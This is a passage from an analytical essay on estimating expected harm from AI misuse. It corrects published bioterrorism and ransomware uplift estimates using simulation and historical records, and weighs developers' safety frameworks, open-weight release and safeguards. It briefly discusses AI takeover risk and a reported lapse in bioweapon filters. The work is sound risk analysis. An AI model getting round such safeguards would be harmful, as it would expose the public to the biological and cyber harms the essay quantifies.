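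If the 50% increase is real, victims' total losses could be rising even though criminals are earning less. Under the SaferAI model's figures for recovery costs and ransoms, 50% more victims and 8% less ransom money would raise total losses by 38% (author's calculation). An analyst who measured harm by ransom payments would report a fall.

### Competition for victims

Multiplying the factors assumes that each successful attack adds its full damage. That fails when attackers compete for the same victims. If $S$ successful attacks fall at random on $V$ vulnerable firms, the number of firms hit at least once is about

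$$V\left(1-e^{-S/V}\right)$$

Suppose 1,000 firms have a certain flaw. Then 200 successful attacks would hit about 181 different firms, and 400 would hit about 330. Doubling the attacks from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of firms hit only from 632 to 865. If a second attack on the same firm did no further damage, the harm would rise by 37% instead of doubling.

Murray and colleagues don't expect their ten gangs to run short of victims. There are tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms, and by one estimate 10% of devices still lack a security fix four months after its release. At a few hundred successful attacks a year, competition for victims would hardly affect the total. Competition matters more when many gangs rush to exploit the same newly discovered flaw.

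Gangs can also run short of staff or of victims willing to pay. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, reports that the price criminals pay for access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. TodayOnChain attributes this partly to AI-assisted tools. If gangs can already buy more access than they can use, an AI that makes break-ins easier will add fewer attacks than the formula predicts. But cheaper access would also raise the number of attackers, because people with less money could start attacking.

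### Defenders who use AI

The SaferAI models leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of small firms without security staff, but the omission makes the estimates too high wherever defenders do respond.

Small improvements in defence multiply in the same way as small gains for attackers. In the ransomware scenario, AI raises the success probability by a factor of 1.7. Defenders could cancel that gain by making each of the nine steps 6% less likely to succeed (author's calculation). AI also raises the number of attacks and the damage, so cancelling the 2.5-fold increase in total loss would take a reduction of about 10% at each step.

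Defenders can also limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. In 2025, an FBI team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it dealt with, according to Security Point Break. Victims of data theft are increasingly refusing to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that among its clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted, only 15% paid in the second quarter of 2026.

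### Criminals who switch methods

An increase in one kind of attack may come from criminals switching from another. Some of the SaferAI experts expected existing gangs to move to smaller firms or to double extortion, which combines encryption with data theft. Suppose a gang costs its victims $8 million a year, and AI leads it to switch to a method that costs them $10 million a year. The added harm is $2 million a year, but an analyst who models only the new method would count $10 million.

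Switching can also make a scenario look less harmful. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey, found that software flaws caused 18% of ransomware attacks, down 14 percentage points in a year, while malicious email and phishing had become the top causes. If the share of gangs using software flaws in the SaferAI model fell from 29% to 18%, the number of gangs in the scenario would drop from about ten to six, and the estimated loss from $102 million to about $60 million (author's calculation). But the gangs no longer counted might still be attacking, using email instead.

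Counting groups can also misstate the number of attackers. Check Point Research found that active ransomware groups rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, as the business broke up into smaller operations. By early 2026 it was consolidating again, and the ten largest groups accounted for 71% of the victims. An analyst who treated each group as one attacker would have recorded a two-thirds increase in attackers, even if the same people had only moved between groups.

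## Checking the total against uncertainty and the historical record

Most of the totals in the two worked estimates come from multiplying one central value for each factor. This makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it hides how wrong the total could be and gives the wrong expected value when the factors are very uncertain.

### Simulating a product

Monte Carlo simulation deals with both problems by repeatedly drawing a random value for every factor mentioned earlier and multiplying the values together. One draw might combine few graduates, a high willingness rate and a mild virus. Righetti ran 100,000 draws for the baseline without substantial help from AI. The result was below 146 deaths a year in 5% of the draws, below 2,000 in half and below 35,000 in 95%.

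Each product is already an average over many years, so the distribution describes uncertainty about the rates, not variation in harm from year to year. Murray and colleagues set up their simulations the same way.

### Why the median is too low

Expected harm is the mean of this distribution. Suppose 90 of 100 equally likely draws give 100 deaths a year and the other ten give 10,000. The median is 100, but the mean is 1,090. A government facing 100 unrelated risks like this one should expect a total of about 109,000 deaths a year, because roughly ten of the risks would cause 10,000 deaths each. Adding the medians would give a total of only 10,000.

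Righetti's headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is a median. To estimate the mean, we can fit a lognormal curve to the published range, which means assuming that the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. For such a curve,

$$\text{mean}=\text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\ln(\text{upper end}/\text{lower end})}{3.29}$$

where the two ends are those of the 90% range, which lie 3.29 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. The wider the range, the further the mean is above the median.

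| Upper end divided by lower end | Mean divided by median (author's calculations) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 240 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 |

The top of the range, 35,000, is about 240 times the bottom, 146. The fitted curve has a median of about 2,300, close to the published 2,000, and a mean of about 9,000 (author's calculation). The expected harm is the mean, so it is about four times the published figure.

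A lognormal shape is reasonable for a product of many independent factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. But half of the mean comes from the 5% of draws above 35,000, where the curve is pure extrapolation from the published range. Counting each of those draws as exactly 35,000 would lower the mean to about 6,200, still three times the median.

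The same problem affects the comparison between scenarios. Righetti says the AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, but that figure is the difference between two medians, 14,000 and 2,000. A lognormal fit to the AI scenario's range has a mean of about 79,000, so the means differ by about 70,000. This fit matches the published figures less closely than the first, since its median is 19,000 rather than 14,000. A curve of the same width with a median of 14,000 would have a mean of about 58,000 (author's calculations).

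The earlier estimate of 780 added deaths a year from one percentage point of uplift among STEM graduates is also too low as an expected value. It uses Righetti's central willingness rate of 0.03 per million, but the range around that rate spans a factor of 100, which puts the mean at about 0.08 per million. Using means for the other factors as well raises the estimate to about 3,000 added deaths a year (author's calculation). The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic needs no correction because it is already close to the mean of its range.

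### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are rare but still common enough to dominate the mean. Epidemic severity seems to follow such a distribution, which is why the average severities described earlier fall so far when the calculation leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the smallest epidemic kills 10,000 people, the largest kills a billion, and the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in that toll. The median epidemic then kills about 40,000 people, and the mean is 3.2 million. Only about one epidemic in 150 kills more than 100 million, but those epidemics contribute more than two-thirds of the mean. Without them, the mean falls to 1.0 million (author's calculations).

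A few dozen epidemics are too few to estimate the frequency of one-in-150 events, so two careful analysts can agree about every epidemic on record and still disagree by a factor of three about the mean number of deaths per epidemic. If the mean is 1 million instead of 2.5 million, the estimate of 780 deaths falls to about 310.

The choice of curve also affects the mean. In the instructions for reviewers, Righetti imagines an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is 1.05 million deaths (Righetti's 1.4 million appears to be an error), and 96% of it comes from the worst outcome. A lognormal curve fitted to the two likelier outcomes has a mean of 0.4 million, and one widened to include the worst outcome has a mean of 2.7 million. Cutting the wider curve off at 10 million deaths lowers its mean to 1.7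 million, still well above 1.05 million.

Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when harm has a heavy tail, because their experts give ranges for the average attack, not for the whole spread of attacks. They recommend modelling extreme events separately. An analyst can do that by reporting one total without extreme events and another with them, so readers can see how much of the expected harm comes from the tail.

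### Comparing implied attempts with recorded ones

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic in the last 30 years. This hardly tests the model, which gives a 95% probability of 30 years without such an epidemic at today's estimated risk, but it is slight evidence against the highest draws for the annual chance of an epidemic. If we fit a lognormal curve to Righetti's range for that chance, accounting for the 30 years lowers the mean from about 0.38% to 0.29% (author's calculation). The reduction should be smaller if making a virus was harder for most of those years.

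Attempts are more informative, because the model predicts many more of them.

| Over 30 years (author's calculations) | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts implied by the willingness rates | 1.4 | 18 | 60 |
| Attempts lasting at least six months | 0.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Attempts lasting at least a year | 0.1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Cases on record | no separate count | 1.4 to 6.5 | up to 6.5 |

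The 6.5 is half of the 13 recorded cases described earlier, and the 1.4 is Rose Hadshar's stricter count scaled to 30 years. Even the 1.4 may be too high, because her cases come from a database of organisations, and the one strong candidate, Aum Shinrikyo, had too many members to count as a lone wolf under Righetti's definition.

Chance can't explain the gap between expected and known attempts. If 18 attempts were expected and every attempt became public, the probability of seeing six or fewer would be about one in a thousand, and of seeing two or fewer about three in a million (author's calculations). The expected number should be somewhat below 18 because there were fewer graduates in the 1990s than there are now, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Either most attempts leave no public trace or the willingness rates are too high.

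Under-reporting could explain much of the gap among STEM graduates, because most attackers give up early and may never be noticed. The model implies only about three attempts by STEM graduates lasting six months or more, which isn't obviously inconsistent with the record.

This explanation works less well for people without a relevant degree. The rate for this group implies that ten of them spent at least six months trying to make an epidemic virus, with little idea of what they were doing, and that the police and the press missed nearly all of them. The rates for both groups are probably several times too high, though the record is too thin to say by how much. The much lower best guess in Righetti's appendix also suggests that they are too high.

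Cutting the rates tenfold would lower the implied number of attempts by STEM graduates to 1.8 in 30 years, about what the stricter reading of the record suggests. The effect on the total depends on whose rates change.

| Expected deaths per year, from central values (author's calculations) | Rates as adopted | All rates cut tenfold | PhDs' rate unchanged, the others cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
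| Baseline | 4,000 | 400 | 3,100 |
| AI scenario | 28,000 | 2,800 | 8,300 |
| Added in the AI scenario | 24,000 | 2,400 | 5,000 |
| Added by one point of uplift among STEM graduates | 780 | 78 | 78 |

The last column probably makes the best use of the evidence. The record provides almost no evidence about biology PhDs, because the model predicts only 1.4 attempts by them in 30 years, and seeing none would be unremarkable. Their attempts account for most of the baseline, so the baseline barely changes. But the deaths added in the AI scenario fall by almost four-fifths, because they come mainly from the groups whose rates look too high.

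For one point of uplift, cutting willingness tenfold lowers the estimate from 780 to 78 a year, and using means instead of medians raises it to about 300 (author's calculation). This is more defensible than 780, though it could still easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Comparing the total with natural epidemics

From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of about 0.029% of the world's population a year, which would be about 2.4 million deaths a year at today's population. That average depends heavily on a few disasters, such as the 1918 influenza. A narrower comparison counts only pandemics the size of COVID-19, with 30 million deaths. Righetti gave reviewers odds of about 1% a year for such a pandemic, as a guide to small probabilities, which implies 300,000 expected deaths a year.

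| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | Share of 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| One point of uplift, central values | 780 | 0.03% |
| Baseline, central values | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Baseline, fitted mean | 9,000 | 0.4% |
| AI scenario, central values | 28,000 | 1.2% |
| AI scenario, fitted mean | 79,000 | 3.3% |
| High estimate for open-weight models | 100,000 | 4.2% |

None of these totals is absurdly large compared with the death toll from natural epidemics. An estimate that lone attackers would kill more people than all natural epidemics combined would need much stronger evidence than any of these estimates have. Death statistics could never confirm the estimates, because deaths from natural epidemics vary so much from decade to decade that an extra 1% on the long-run average would be undetectable.

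### Which factors matter most

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain factors affect the total most. In the simplest version, the analyst moves one factor from the bottom of its range to the top while holding the others at their central values. The table shows the results for one percentage point of uplift among STEM graduates, starting from an estimate of 780 deaths a year.

| Factor (totals are author's calculations) | 90% range | Added deaths per year |
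|---|---|---|
| Number of STEM graduates | 10–40 million | 390–1,560 |
| Success outside the laboratory | 10%–70% | 300–2,100 |
| Willingness per million per year | 0.003–0.3 | 78–7,800 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10%–40% | 390–1,560 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 31–3,100 |

Willingness and deaths per epidemic account for about 85% of the uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale (author's calculation). Police and intelligence files on abandoned plots might narrow the range considerably, and Righetti suggests government agencies are better placed than outside researchers to reduce this uncertainty.

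Changing one factor at a time misses the interactions described earlier. Factors can also be correlated in the analyst's uncertainty. If making a virus is easier than experts think, more people may also be willing to try, so high values of the two factors belong together. A simulation that draws them independently will produce too few draws in which both are high. With lognormal curves, a correlation $\rho$ between the logarithms of two factors multiplies the mean of their product by

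$$e^{\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Using Righetti's ranges for STEM graduates' willingness and laboratory success, a correlation of 0.5 between the two would raise the mean 2.2-fold (author's calculation). The median would not change, so an analyst who reported only medians would not notice the error of ignoring the correlation.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They do account for correlation among each expert's estimates. An expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them, so each draw takes every factor from the same expert. Combining one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage would average out some of the disagreement and make the total look more certain than it is.

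### The false-precision objection

An annual risk of 1.05% is a product of judgments, one of which could be off by a factor of a hundred, even though it looks like a measurement. Readers tend to remember the number without its range. The SaferAI team advises against using the exact figures from its cybercrime estimates for decisions.

Specialists in terrorism risk have argued for years about how to assess the risk of rare attacks. According to Righetti's review, many of them think these analyses should be "semi-quantitative", with qualitative considerations alongside the numbers. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, pointed out that checking forecasts of rare events against the past reveals little about how accurate the forecasts are. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism.

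The usual reply is that anyone deciding whether to release a model has to judge the risk anyway, and a number makes that judgment easier to challenge. Suppose two analysts both call the risk from a model "low". One thinks hardly anyone would attempt an attack, and puts willingness at a tenth of Righetti's rate. The other accepts that rate but thinks released viruses would nearly always die out, and puts the chance of an epidemic at 2% instead of 20%. Both arrive at 78 added deaths a year for one point of uplift, but their inputs show a disagreement that the word "low" hides. If the police then disclosed a dozen abandoned plots, the first analyst should raise the estimate, while the second would have little reason to.

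Murray and colleagues make a similar argument and offer a little evidence that experts can spot bad estimates. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false values supported by invented reasons. The expert objected to all three. But this was one person in a field with plenty of data, so the result offers little reassurance about estimates of people's willingness to start an epidemic, where a false value might look as plausible as the real one.

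The evidence doesn't distinguish 1.05% from 0.7% or 2%, so the objection to decimal places is valid. Reporting "about 1%, and possibly ten times more or less" would lose no information. The objection is less convincing as a reason to avoid numbers, because the alternatives are just as uncertain but make the uncertainty harder to see.

As a compromise, some analysts assign each risk to a band that spans a factor of ten. This avoids false precision, but it suits one-off assessments better than a series of releases. If each release raises expected harm by 20%, it takes about 13 releases to raise the total tenfold (author's calculation), so an assessor who looked only at the band would report no change after most of them.

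## Using the total in a release decision

To decide on a release, a developer or government has to compare the total with a limit on acceptable harm or with the benefits of releasing the model. Both comparisons are easier if the harm is expressed in money.

Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Figures like this reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the 12,000 added deaths a year in Righetti's AI scenario come to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. The estimate leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage, and applies an American value to deaths worldwide.

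| Estimate of added harm (values are author's calculations) | Deaths per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI scenario, fitted means | 70,000 | $610 billion |
| AI scenario, Righetti's medians | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| AI scenario, willingness cut tenfold except for PhDs | 5,000 | $44 billion |
| One point of uplift among STEM graduates, central values | 780 | $6.8 billion |
| The same, with willingness cut tenfold and means | 300 | $2.6 billion |

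OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti concludes that the AI scenario meets this definition. It meets the threshold for deaths, but $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions", and the value of lives lost isn't economic damage in the usual sense.

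A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's definition considers the size of a harm but not its probability. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people, so each counts as severe whether its annual probability is 1% or one in a billion. A limit on expected harm has to take that probability into account.

The UK's National Risk Register does this by placing each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Righetti plots the estimates on a version of this grid, where the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year moves the risk into a more worrying category. One percentage point of uplift, which adds about 0.03% a year, probably wouldn't change the category.

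### What developers' frameworks limit

OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds by what a model can do, not by the total harm expected from all its users. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed as new models are released. But the threshold doesn't depend on how many people would misuse the model.

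In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it judges the remaining risk, but its risk tiers again describe capabilities. The loss threshold applies to a single incident, so ten thousand frauds of $150,000 each could cost $1.5 billion in total without any of them coming near it.

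These rules may change soon. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without making clear how much assurance is enough. A numerical limit would make that clear, but someone would have to justify the number.

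Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It says developers should argue convincingly that individual users and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard considers each user or team separately, so a model that raised the chance of laboratory success from 1% to 2% might meet it and still add hundreds of expected deaths a year.

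Anthropic does require something closer to a total in its regular risk reports, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being risky too, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and concluded that its activities pass a societal cost-benefit test. That conclusion is hard to check because the risk is rated in words rather than numbers. Two of the four ratings rose in August, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

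### Counting the benefits

Supporters of open release have a good case that goes well beyond saving money. Kapoor and colleagues, whose marginal-risk framework appears above, argue that open models spread the power to decide what AI may do, encourage innovation and competition, and let outside scientists examine models in ways that a paid service doesn't allow. If a few companies would otherwise control who can use advanced AI and for what, the loss could be very large, and no one has a credible dollar figure for it.

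This is a stronger argument for having capable open models than for including every kind of knowledge in them. A model with little knowledge of virology would spread power almost as well as one with a lot.

For benefits that do have a price, only the difference between open and closed release counts, because people could get most of the value from a closed model. Suppose 100 million people each gain $1 a month from having the weights rather than a paid service. The benefit is $1.2 billion a year, which outweighs 78 expected deaths (valued at about $0.7 billion) but not 300 ($2.6 billion).

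The benefits and the harm also have to cover the same period. If a rival would release an equally useful open model in three months, the developer should count only three months of added benefits and added harm. Shortening the period makes both smaller but doesn't change which is larger.

### Accepting a large cost to reduce larger risks

The high estimate of 100,000 deaths a year implies a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, if each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million with some allowance for wider economic damage. For ordinary benefits to match that cost, releasing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than keeping the same model closed would. That seems unlikely, since most businesses can use a closed model for the same work.

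Some people who accept all of this still think releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because they expect far more deaths from later AI systems that humans can't control. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies retrain models, study them without safeguards and examine their internal workings, which could help make later systems safer. Open models also let the public and governments see what AI can do, which may lead them to take the dangers more seriously.

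This argument can outweigh 100,000 deaths a year because the expected death toll from AI takeover may be far larger. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes over, and that the expected death toll from AI is 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights would then only have to reduce this risk by one part in 16,000 to make up for each year of added bioterrorism (author's calculation). If the expected toll were a hundred times smaller, the reduction would have to be one part in 160.

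However, nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, or even tell whether it helps or hurts. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could bring the dangerous systems sooner. If that raised the larger risk by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected harm instead of offsetting it. Critics also say that by 2025 safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models from DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by releasing only small models, at least until small models are dangerous too.

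People who hold this view don't necessarily campaign for release, because the deaths are a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. They don't campaign against it either, because they think release is probably beneficial on balance and that fighting the many supporters of open models would hurt them politically. They would still press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers, and they consider it aggressive for a company to release such a model on its own authority.

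Supporters of the argument accept that it gets much weaker if AI companies give outside safety researchers better access to closed models. They also accept that it probably fails for models that can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and operate independently, or help to design new biological weapons. The argument dates from 2025, and models have become far more capable since then, so anyone using it now should first check whether the model has any of these capabilities.

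### Safeguards as multipliers

Besides releasing a model unchanged or withholding it, a developer can add safeguards that reduce the expected harm. Because the formula is a product, halving any one factor for every group halves the total. Three independent safeguards that each halve a different factor would reduce the 24,000 added deaths in the AI scenario to 3,000. Getting below a limit of 300 would take seven halvings in that scenario, but only two for one point of uplift, where the total is 780 added deaths.

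| Safeguard | What it reduces | Evidence for the size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | The model's uplift, $\Delta p$ | Weak; results so far are mixed |
| Screening DNA orders | Success outside the laboratory, with or without AI | Mostly forecasts |
| Delaying release | The time over which the release adds harm | Good for the lag between models, poor for what defenders do with it |

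Righetti lists data removal among the measures that can substantially reduce risk, but doesn't say by how much. In the gpt-oss result described earlier, roughly halving several biology datasets had no substantial effect on the model's scores, though more thorough removal might work better. An analyst who enters a factor of one half for this safeguard is guessing, and should also calculate the total assuming no reduction.

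Screening lowers the baseline as well as the added harm. If it halved everyone's chance of success outside the laboratory, total deaths in the AI scenario would fall from 28,000 to 14,000 a year. Data removal that halved the model's contribution would leave 16,000, because it would not reduce the 4,000 deaths expected without the model. But if screening stopped only people without a biology PhD, the added deaths would fall by 44% instead of 50% (author's calculations).

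The survey forecast a large reduction from screening and closed, well-protected models combined, so it doesn't provide a separate factor for screening. A model might also help attackers get around screening. Righetti includes that ability in the AI scenario, so screening could become less effective when it is most needed.

The effect of a delay is simpler to calculate. If a rival would release an equally useful model in a year, waiting three months removes a quarter of the harm that the release would add. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the three months to fix flaws, but few defences against epidemics improve much in that time.

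Multiplying the effects of safeguards together assumes that they fail independently. If people skilled enough to get past one can usually get past the others, the combined reduction will be smaller than the calculated one.

Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If filters block 95% of dangerous help but cover only 90% of use, 14.5% gets through, almost three times the 5% the developer might have assumed (author's calculation). Such gaps also matter for open models, because the harm from releasing weights depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work.

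### Deciding what to measure next

More research is worth paying for only if a possible result would change the decision. Let $B$ be the added benefit of open weights, and $\Delta H$ the added harm in the same unit. If the alternative is a closed release, with a net value of zero in this comparison, a study that revealed the true harm would be worth

$$E\big[\max(B-\Delta H,\,0)\big]-\max\big(B-E[\Delta H],\,0\big)$$

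The first term is the average result if the developer learns the harm before deciding, and the second is the result of deciding now.

This example uses the invented benefit of $1.2 billion a year, with a 70% chance that the harm is $0.4 billion and a 30% chance that it is $7.8 billion. The expected harm is $2.6 billion, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer should keep the weights closed. With a perfect study, there is a 70% chance that the developer would learn the harm is the lower amount and could release the weights for a net gain of $0.8 billion. The study is therefore worth 0.7 × $0.8 billion, or $560 million for a year of use.

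A weaker study may be worth nothing. Suppose its most favourable result would lower the chance of the high harm from 30% to 15%. The expected harm would still be $1.5 billion, more than the benefit, so the developer would keep the weights closed whatever the study found.

The same test shows when a larger laboratory trial would be useful. Suppose a government will accept at most 300 added deaths a year. At Righetti's adopted willingness rate for STEM graduates, the existing trial's pooled result implies 330 added deaths a year, with a range from 200 fewer deaths to 1,260 more. A more precise trial could easily change the decision. If willingness is ten times lower, the whole range is below 130 deaths, and greater precision wouldn't change the decision. So it makes sense to look at police and intelligence files on abandoned plots before paying for a bigger trial of the same models. This reasoning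 doesn't apply to a trial of much stronger models, because its result could be far outside the old range.

A factor can be very uncertain and still not be worth studying. Estimates of deaths per epidemic vary widely, but more work on past epidemics would narrow the range only a little, because the average depends on a few extreme cases. Righetti names the viability of known viruses as one of the weakest parts of the evidence. Research that settled this question could tell attackers which virus to make, so it might cause more harm than it would prevent by improving the release decision.

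The cost of a study includes any delay to a release that would otherwise go ahead. In the invented example, a three-month delay would cost $300 million. But a developer can offer the model as a closed service in the meantime, and any attempts at misuse that it detects would be evidence about the number of attackers. If the results are bad, the developer can still withhold the weights.
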